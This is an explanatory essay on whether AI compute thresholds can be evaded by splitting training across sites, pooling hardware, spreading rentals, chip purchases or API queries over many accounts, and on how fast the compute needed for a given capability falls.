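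*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Existing internet links between data centres can supply the bandwidth this method needs, but it is 14 times the upload speed of the typical home connection.

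None of these methods reduces the amount of calculation. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use their compute, but not how much they need.

### How much compute splitting wastes

They may need more. When sites train apart, some of their work pulls in conflicting directions, and averaging partly cancels it out. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in the number of sites costs the same factor, the total loss for *n* sites is

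1.5^(log₈ n)

For 64 sites, or 8^2, this gives a factor of 1.5^2 = 2.25. Ten thousand is about 8^4.43, so a run across 10,000 sites would need 1.5^4.43, or about six, times the compute of a centralised run to produce an equally good model.

A launderer who divides cash among couriers loses only their 3 percent commission. A developer who splits a training run across eight sites loses a third of the compute, by Epoch's estimate, and one who uses 10,000 sites loses five-sixths.

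This loss of efficiency makes it harder to evade a threshold on total training compute. Suppose a developer could train a model at one site with 8×10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training the same model across eight sites would take 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Both the EU and California count the whole run wherever the chips are, so spreading it out may make it harder to detect but does not lower the figure the developer has to declare. Whether a limit on cluster size applies, however, can depend on how regulators define a cluster.

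The 1.5 figure may already be out of date. The Google team trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters using eight separate groups of chips, and at each size the results matched ordinary training. In a longer test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for the conventional version, and 58.8 compared with 58.7 on tests with images. The team also reports that the method does better relative to ordinary training as models grow. Benchmark averages are a coarse measure, though, and a model trained with a third less compute might score almost as well. The tests also provide little evidence about training across thousands of sites, where the estimate of a sixfold loss is extrapolated from results with eight.

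### One developer with many sites

In 2024, when researchers had shown much less of this, Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that splitting training runs could make compute thresholds ineffective. It asked how many ways there were to divide 10^26 operations and pointed out that evaders could use a threshold for customer checks to decide how small to make the pieces. It also listed open questions, including whether one run could use data centres with different owners or different types of chip. Developers have since done both, at scales far below 10^26 operations. The article covered two situations that have very different consequences for oversight. A rich company may spread its own hardware over several sites, or many people may pool hardware they own separately. Kryś and colleagues propose calling the first distributed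 training and the second decentralised training, because policy discussions often confuse them.

Rich companies have good reason to spread a training run across sites, because no single place can easily supply several gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites would exchange full gradients after every batch, so splitting the run would not reduce the model's quality. Each batch would take about 5 seconds, and the exchange about a quarter of a second. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take only 5 days longer.

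The developer would need 4,800 km of new fibre, with a capacity 30 times that of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch puts the cost of the whole network at $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. The chips would cost about another $150 billion. For a company that can afford this, the low-communication methods are convenient but not necessary, because it can buy the bandwidth.

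AI companies already split some training runs across data centres. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though neither has published the distances between the sites. According to the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Epoch still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power. More sites mean more permits, more points of failure and more complicated engineering, and a future training method might need faster links than a dispersed network can provide.

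This kind of splitting hides very little. The smallest site in Epoch's design would draw 300 megawatts, nearly as much as the original Colossus, and laying the new fibre would require construction across several states. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several locations. A registry of chip owners would list the same few companies however many buildings they used. If every leading company dispersed its hardware, regulators would have more addresses to track but no reason to look at individuals.

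For training runs below the frontier, an evader might be able to use much smaller sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman's modelling study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training on dispersed hardware could exceed the proposed or existing thresholds. The estimated cost ranges from under $2 million at 10^24 FLOP, which is already more than a small actor can spend, to billions of dollars at 10^26 FLOP.

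### Many owners pooling their hardware

Pooling is the version of distributed training that could matter to small actors. By mid-2025, the most prominent startups working on it had raised about $145 million, according to Kryś and colleagues. The model size and amount of training text are public for three pooled runs, so the 6ND formula gives their training compute. Epoch's estimates imply that xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run in 2025, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

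| Run | Report or release | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 FLOP | about 8,000 |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 FLOP | about 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | about 1,000 |

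The comparison flatters the pooled runs, because the largest runs have kept growing since Grok 4.

In July 2026 Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an article by an advocate of pooled training, still described a 72-billion-parameter model as the record for size. But 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 with technology developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 it announced that it was retraining the model in public. The number of parameters alone does not determine how much compute training uses. A model of that size would use more compute than Covenant-72B only if it were trained on more than about 740 billion tokens.

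Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run without approval, and at least 70 participants contributed to it. A validating program checked their updates, chose the best ones for each round and rewarded the contributors through a blockchain. It accepted updates from at most 20 participants per round, and from 16.9 on average. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were working 94.5 percent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model, the figure was about 82 percent.

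Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to provide at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are newer and more expensive than H100s. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025. Participants could rent the hardware, but each one still controlled far more computing power than a gaming computer has.

The resulting model was about as good as a centralised one of similar size. It answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training recipes, so these scores can't isolate the effect of splitting. The scores do suggest that splitting training among about 20 participants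 reduces performance only modestly. However, LLaMA-2-70B was already about three years old at the time of the comparison.

The largest documented pooled run also used little compute compared with what one buyer can rent, since $1 million buys about 5.3×10^23 FLOP at the October 2026 index price. A single small actor could therefore match that run in an ordinary data centre, without the loss from splitting or the need to coordinate 70 strangers. Pooling might save participants money if they already own idle chips, but it has not yet given small actors more compute than one of them could rent.

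Some projects try to include weaker machines. Pluralis Research uses pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds only part of the model, so a consumer card can take part. Communication between the parts grows in proportion to the model's width, while computation grows with the square of the width, so wider models spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network. Pluralis also compresses the data passing between layers by a factor of up to 100. In June 2026 it trained an 8-billion-parameter model across thousands of different chips, from high-end machines down to gaming computers, according to Fair Observer. Individuals can therefore join in training, although this model has only about a ninth as many parameters as Covenant-72B.

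Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its better attempts, is easier to divide. Separate machines can generate the attempts, which is a form of inference, using copies of the model that are a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect generated attempts on more than 800 machines, which did four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. This part of AI development comes closest to being as divisible as cash, because each attempt is useful separately and nobody has to merge the machines' parameters. But the project started from a 32-billion-parameter model that another developer had trained, and later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 performed worse than that model. Kryś and colleagues caution that pooled training may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect used centralised hardware for its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3.

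### Whether pooled training can catch up

Experts have disagreed about whether the internet could ever support a frontier run. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that a network of ordinary computers could hardly do it, because connections are too slow and unreliable. Epoch's December 2025 review is more optimistic. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple methods to save bandwidth. The review estimates that stronger compression would allow a run with about 64 times as much compute, and that overlapping communication with training would multiply this by another 4. Together these would take INTELLECT-1's 6×10^22 FLOP to about 1.5×10^25. The methods may not all work together at that scale, but Epoch expects pooled projects to run short of chips before bandwidth.

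The scale of pooled runs has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20 times a year, while frontier training has grown about 5 times a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year. Closing a thousandfold gap would then take

ln(1,000) / ln(20/5) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either figure depends heavily on the growth rate. If pooled training grew tenfold a year, closing a thousandfold gap would take ten years.

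The latest record suggests that growth may already have slowed. The largest documented total rose about eightfold in the 15 months between Prime Intellect's report on INTELLECT-1 (December 2024) and Lidin and colleagues' report (March 2026), or only about fivefold a year. At that rate, pooled training would grow as fast as the frontier but never catch up. However, two runs are too few to establish a trend, and the early growth started from tiny experiments, which are easy to scale up.

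To see how many chips a pooled project might attract, Epoch looks at two large networks built for other purposes. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43×10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, it could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and twice the EU's threshold. However, Kryś and colleagues warn against translating this figure directly into AI training, which places different demands on the hardware. If each of the network's roughly 280,000 graphics chips counted as a separate site, the formula for the loss from splitting would give a factor of about 11. The resulting model might then be no better than one trained centrally with 2×10^24 FLOP.

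Bitcoin is a more generous comparison because its participants earn money. Its network contains about $30 billion worth of infrastructure. The same amount spent on AI hardware would pay for a gigawatt site and a training run of about 3×10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin chips can't be used for AI training because they do only one kind of calculation, but the comparison shows how much strangers will invest when a network pays them, as Covenant-72B's network did on a far smaller scale.

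From these two cases, Epoch concludes that pooled networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as they do today. It expects this to sustain the current growth for three to six years. At a constant twentyfold growth per year, though, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Catching up in five years would require roughly 3-million-fold growth (20^5), far beyond Epoch's range. This supports Epoch's conclusion that pooled training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

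Legal compute thresholds are fixed while the frontier moves, so pooled runs could cross them much sooner than they could reach the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half the compute at which the proposed treaty's ban would begin, and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the record for pooled runs grew only fivefold a year, it would pass the EU threshold around March 2028. A run of that size will be further behind the frontier by then than it is now, but EU law will still presume that the model poses systemic risk. Epoch observes that pooled projects limit the size of models governments can regulate by watching large data centres.

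*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs. It also reports an argument by a researcher named Mueller that AI compute is "just distributed computing". He argues that governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Both claims depend on growth that pooled projects have not yet achieved.

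If a pooled run did cross a threshold, a government could place duties on its organisers and on the companies that host the exchanged updates, much as the Bank Secrecy Act placed duties on banks. Regulators then might not have to pursue every contributor. The organisers of the documented runs are companies that published their methods and results under their own names, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage at a single American company, Cloudflare. This approach would fail if contributors coordinated without an organiser or central service. Several startups want to build a network that allows this, but Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none had fully done so. Regulators overseeing a run on such a network would have to start with the people who supplied the chips.

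## Splitting chip purchases, cloud rentals and user accounts

A launderer who hires couriers mainly borrows their names. AI developers can do the same by renting computing through several accounts, buying chips through several companies, or querying another developer's model through thousands of registered users. Developers who split rentals or purchases still have to use the hardware for training, while those who split queries only have to collect the answers in one file.

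### Checking who rents

The idea of customer checks for cloud companies came directly from banking. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expected some customers to respond as launderers had, by breaking large projects into sub-projects below the reporting threshold. Each provider would have to notice when one entity posed as several customers. Many probably do this already to enforce their terms of service. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to catch buyers who spread their orders over several companies. They also worried about shell companies, which hide their real owners. Since few organisations want very large amounts of computing, they thought government investigators could check some of these customers directly.

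*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that a provider can fairly easily spot a run spread over its own data centres but can't see what a customer does with its competitors. However, it argues that evaders would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity, and that the search would get harder as training runs grew. The paper also argues that providers already hold most of the technical data a regulator would need, and that they can tell roughly how much computing a job used, and whether it was training or inference, without seeing anything confidential.

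*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, also by Heim and Egan, proposes monitoring compute use below the threshold only in aggregate. The US Commerce Department would regularly collect figures on how much computing cloud companies had contracted to each region of the world. An unexplained rise in small orders might then reveal structuring without anyone disclosing customers' names.

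The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed mandatory checks on cloud customers on 29 January 2024. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the proposal would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run written customer identification programmes and to report foreign persons who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let the department bar certain foreigners from American cloud services. Only the reporting duty depended on the size of the model. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so the identification duty would probably have applied even to very small accounts.

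The proposal has had no visible result. It rested on two executive orders, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, the 2023 order on AI, has since been revoked. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the proposal as unenacted in March 2025. In June 2026 *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), noted that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or tell the government about them. CNAS thought providers probably collected some information on their largest customers anyway.

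### Chips rented abroad

A narrower US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes these and similar rentals as legal at the time and in no way clandestine. BIS (2026) presented its rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule was therefore a response to evasion by large companies that rented chips instead of buying them and did not need to split anything.

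Exporters and later holders of covered chips now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's rated speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so the limit works out at

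12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96, or 758 H100s

Only 334 of the newer B200s would exceed the limit. At a useful speed of 4×10^14 FLOP per second each, 758 H100s could do about 9.6×10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the EU's threshold. Renting them for the year would cost about $18 million at the October 2026 index price. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, its rental was about seven times the limit, and Tencent's was 45 times.

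The limit is strict by earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. However, the old limit applied to shipments and the new one applies to access, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The rule counters attempts to split a rental or disguise the renter in several ways. It adds together the capacity of linked data centres, including those with only digital links, much as banks add up one person's deposits at different branches. Morrison Foerster identifies this method as one the industry should comment on. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A data centre that already has its chips may need permission if it later starts serving the restricted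 companies.

Enforcement depends on chip sellers knowing their customers' customers. To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, a seller must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide these records, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. A foreign operator that wants American chips therefore has a reason to identify all its customers, even those far below the limit, just as some banks record small cash transactions.

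The checks also cost money. Tan expects providers to bear most of the burden, because BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on physical chips. He warns that foreign data centres might switch to Chinese hardware to avoid the paperwork. He would start with customers already on a US restricted list and audit others only if they rent more than a certain amount of compute, which would spare small customers.

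The rule still does not cover computing rented inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives has passed, would cover both cases by treating remote access as an export. Without that law, the new rule is legally vulnerable. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now also claims that a 2023 rule already forbade some of these rentals. Prosecutors similarly stretched older laws to cover split deposits before these became a specific offence in 1986.

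### Recognising one run under several names

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) distinguish three forms of compute structuring. A developer can split a training run into stages, each of which continues training the model from the previous stage. It can also run parts of the training side by side under different accounts and periodically combine their updates. Or it can disguise training as another kind of work.

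Splitting a run into successive stages under different names is the easiest method, because the technical work barely changes and it requires little beyond extra paperwork. The stages don't have to exchange updates as simultaneous parts do, which weakens one of the main differences between computing and cash. Laws that count total training compute still cover the run, but only if someone can connect the names.

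Seferis and Fist base their detection method on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
2. Providers can measure how much hardware a job uses, for how long, and how much data it exchanges, without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body.
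5. A developer wants to finish training a frontier model within about 18 months.

The method first classifies each job by its total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines, with a limit for each. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as possible training. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold to catch pieces of a larger run. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

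It then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. Jobs that follow one another count together, and so do simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three to four years, someone inspects the customer. Disguising the work doesn't help much, in their view, because a developer can add false activity but can't remove the calculations that training requires.

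The test of speed could affect many more customers than the test of total compute. Taking the 10^26 threshold as the size of a frontier model, and three years as the time limit, gives

10^26 FLOP / 94.7 million seconds ≈ 1.06×10^18 FLOP per second

That is about 2,600 H100s at the useful speed assumed here. A company that rented that many for one day would pay about $170,000 and use less than a thousandth of the threshold, but the method as written would still mark it for inspection. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because, they argue, only a few companies can finance frontier training, but far more companies could afford a one-day rental of this size.

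### What the method depends on

The small number of providers is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because an evader who splits a run among ten companies needs each to host only a tenth of it. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips were B200s, they had the rated computing power of about 5,200 H100s and could do a tenth of a run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 55 days. Data centres much smaller than the largest could therefore each host a useful part of such a run. The safeguard is stronger for the largest models, which take several times more compute to train.

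The method depends most on the assumption that customers' identities are verified. It runs once for each customer identifier, so if one developer has five identifiers, it produces five smaller totals. Pooling the reports would not correct this, because the central body would receive the same five identifiers. Seferis and Fist treat the assumption as largely met, since cloud companies already record names, billing addresses, card details and network addresses. But these records identify whoever opened the account, who may be acting for someone else. Egan and Heim raised concerns about shell companies in 2023, and Tan still listed them among the obstacles to enforcement in 2026.

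If identity checks fail, the method can't add up the stages of a run. Accounts that train simultaneously still have to exchange data, and Kryś and colleagues think providers might recognise a divided run from the amount of traffic and where it goes. They add that this would be difficult unless providers shared information, and that work on customer checks is advancing too slowly. The pooled reports in the fourth assumption would let providers share that information, but Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate to establish them fully.

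Seferis and Fist name only one case in which their method fails: training with almost no communication between the parts. When they wrote, experiments had reduced traffic about 500-fold with small models on a few servers. They argued that even a thousandfold reduction would leave visible traffic at frontier scale. The Covenant-72B training run has since reduced traffic more than 4,000-fold, though that model is far from the frontier.

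They count it as a success if an evader has to spread a run over three years or more, because by then the frontier will have moved on and regulators will have had time to react. They don't claim to make evasion impossible. A delay that long is effective against a company in a commercial race. A small actor who wants one particular capability can wait, but can't afford a run large enough to need splitting. For rented computing, both the known cases and the proposed checks therefore mostly concern large customers. Small customers are affected because providers have to identify everyone to find out who is large.

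### Chips bought through intermediaries

Criminal cases show how buyers use other companies' names. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people in Florida over the export of 400 Nvidia A100s to China, partly through a company that presented itself as a property business. Prosecutors say the four received about $3.9 million from China. In December the department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with an American server manufacturer. The prosecutors allege that the three helped send restricted servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer.

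Some of the intermediaries were very small businesses, but they handled large orders. Even the Florida case involved about $4 million, four times the budget of a small actor. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 400 A100s could do about 1.6×10^24 FLOP in a year, which is above the threshold for the ban in the proposed treaty. As in smurfing, people of modest means lent their names to a richer principal. The cases don't show small actors acquiring chips for themselves.

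Prosecutors choose large cases, so the record may omit people who carry a few chips across a border. However, a small buyer inside the United States has no export rule to evade and can order a few H100s openly. The November rule responded to smuggling with restrictions based on the recipient's location and ownership. It requires licences for covered chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. FinCEN's border orders also singled out particular places.

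The proposed treaty would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which would make splitting purchases worthwhile for small actors. At about $31,000 per H100, $1 million buys 32, twice the limit. Two people who split that purchase evenly would each be exactly at the limit. Regulators could enforce the limit only if they knew who owned even small numbers of chips, and current laws don't require anyone to track ownership at that scale.

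### Questions put through many accounts

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In a February 2026 report on what it called distillation attacks, the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models in this way. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

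These are Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders can't easily check them. The company also has an interest in the matter, since the three are its competitors and it has argued for stricter chip controls. If the figures are right, the average account had about 670 exchanges:

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 667

A busy user could easily ask that many questions in a few months, so a limit on each account would do little to stop an organised campaign. The average does not reflect how unevenly the accounts were used.

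Answers from a model can be accumulated across accounts, much like cash, because each is a separate training example whose value doesn't depend on which account obtained it. Ten accounts that collect a thousand answers each supply the same material as one account that collects ten thousand, and the accounts don't need to communicate with each other. This is the closest AI equivalent to splitting $90,000 into ten deposits of $9,000. The comparison is imperfect because repeated answers add little to training, and a student model rarely acquires all of its teacher's abilities.

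Distillation on this scale is cheap enough for a small actor. Suppose each exchange yields 1,000 tokens of useful text, so that 16 million yield 1.6×10^10. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on them once would take

6 × 7×10^10 × 1.6×10^10 ≈ 6.7×10^21 FLOP

This would cost about $13,000 at the October rental price. At $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $240,000. The calculation leaves out skilled staff and the student model's original training, which the developer must pay for unless it starts from an open-weight model. The only culprits Anthropic named were companies that train large models of their own, so its report shows that organised groups can divide their questions among accounts, but it doesn't show that individuals do so.

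### Which laws add the pieces together

Congress needed an offence of structuring because only banks had a duty to report. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act place their duties on the developer, who would also be the one splitting the work. A developer who trains above the threshold through ten accounts and reports nothing has already broken the law, so neither law needs a separate offence. The same problem would arise if governments made cloud companies report large customers, because a customer who split the work between providers might leave none of them with anything to report. US export regulations avoid this problem by banning any act intended to evade them.

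When a model is trained in stages, California adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original run. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which would cost over $6 million to rent. A small actor who modifies such a model stays well below this.

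Counting compute works poorly against distillation, even though the EU's total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Generating each token takes only about two operations per parameter. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters at a time, 1.6×10^10 tokens take about 3.2×10^21 FLOP. Adding this to the training in the example above gives just under 10^22 FLOP, about a thousandth of the EU's threshold. This total leaves out the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher, which the student benefits from.

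New York's legislature took another approach in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which would have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's, so the clause shows what legislators considered but may not reflect developers' obligations when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In any case, $5 million is five times the budget of a small actor, and the distillation in the example would cost about a twentieth of that.

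The company that hosts the teacher model can notice distillation much more easily than a regulator counting FLOP. Anthropic responded to the campaigns by tightening identity checks for some kinds of account and sharing technical information with other AI companies and cloud providers, neither of which required a new law. Of the three kinds of splitting, the use of many user accounts has most clearly led to closer checks on ordinary users, because the evaders used the same kind of account that ordinary users do.

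## How fast the computing needed for a given capability falls

A small actor who can't afford a large training run can also wait for better methods and data to make it cheaper, without splitting the run, using someone else's name or opening extra accounts. Launderers can't do the same, because waiting doesn't make it easier to deposit $1 million unreported.

### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

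Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) analyse this process with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training costs fall because better chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

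As costs fall, more people can afford to train a model with a given capability (the access effect), and a given budget buys a more capable model (the performance effect). The performance effect helps the largest spenders too. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company at the frontier, a smaller company and an individual with little money. The large company reaches a new capability first. The smaller company follows, then eventually the individual, but by then the large company has moved on to something better.

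The model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and everyone benefits equally from better methods, so the ratio between two developers never changes. If a company trains with 170 times as much compute as a small actor and methods improve threefold, both get three times as much from their compute and the ratio is still 170. In practice the gap has widened, because the compute used in frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. Large developers may also keep their best methods to themselves.

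Small actors therefore don't catch up with the frontier by waiting. But someone who wants to cause a particular harm needs only enough capability for that harm, and the compute needed for that level of capability keeps falling. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to many smaller groups the critical period. Governments can use this period to prepare defences, and leading developers can use their stronger models to find software flaws before others exploit them with weaker ones. Using stronger models for defence may work less well in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

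A lead also matters less once performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending can't improve them much. Heim and Pilz conclude that oversight of the largest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". How long it can do so depends on how fast the required compute falls.

### Calculating the wait

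Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it takes

C = C₀ / g^t

At g = 3, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. To find the wait for someone who can afford B FLOP, set C equal to B and solve for t:

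t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln(g)

Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold. A small actor can afford 6×10^23, so the ratio is about 170. At g = 3 the wait is

ln(170) / ln(3) = 5.14 / 1.10 ≈ 4.7 years

Errors in C₀ or B matter much less than errors in g. If the capability needed twice as much compute, the wait at g = 3 would be less than eight months longer. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, a common estimate of the long-run trend, the wait would fall to 3.8 years. Chip rents have instead risen 35 percent this year, but that delays a small actor by only about three months at g = 3.

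### Estimates of the yearly fall

The most widely used estimate of g is about 3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained it in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by fitting a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports. That works out at

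2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7 per year

The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stages in which developers train it to follow instructions or reason through problems. It also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

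The estimates in Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) include some of the gains from later training stages. Their main method gives a fall of about sixfold a year, with results from twofold to 50-fold for different families of models. As a check, they looked for individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute, a method they call "quite unreliable". The median fall was about tenfold a year, but the examples ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

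Aaron Scher, one of the designers of the proposed treaty, asked a narrower question in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025): once a model has reached a capability, how fast does the compute needed to match it fall? He took scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of several score levels, he selected the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line shows the compute falling by a factor of 16 per year. A mean weighted by his own judgement of the levels gives a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60. After considering other evidence, he expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

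The higher figure, 60, depends heavily on the line for one score level. Nine levels received any weight. Compute fell between 8.6- and 70-fold a year at seven of them, and 210-fold at another. The line for the ninth implies a 30,000-fold fall, because it extrapolates less than seven months of data to a full year. Without that line, the weighted mean would be about 25, so Scher's data support a figure of 16 to 25 better than one of 60.

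Estimates from 2026 have not narrowed the range. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, after allowing for all stages of training. Tadepalli pools four earlier estimates and gets about 2.5. He gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models because he is asking how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. His figure is therefore only indirect evidence about training.

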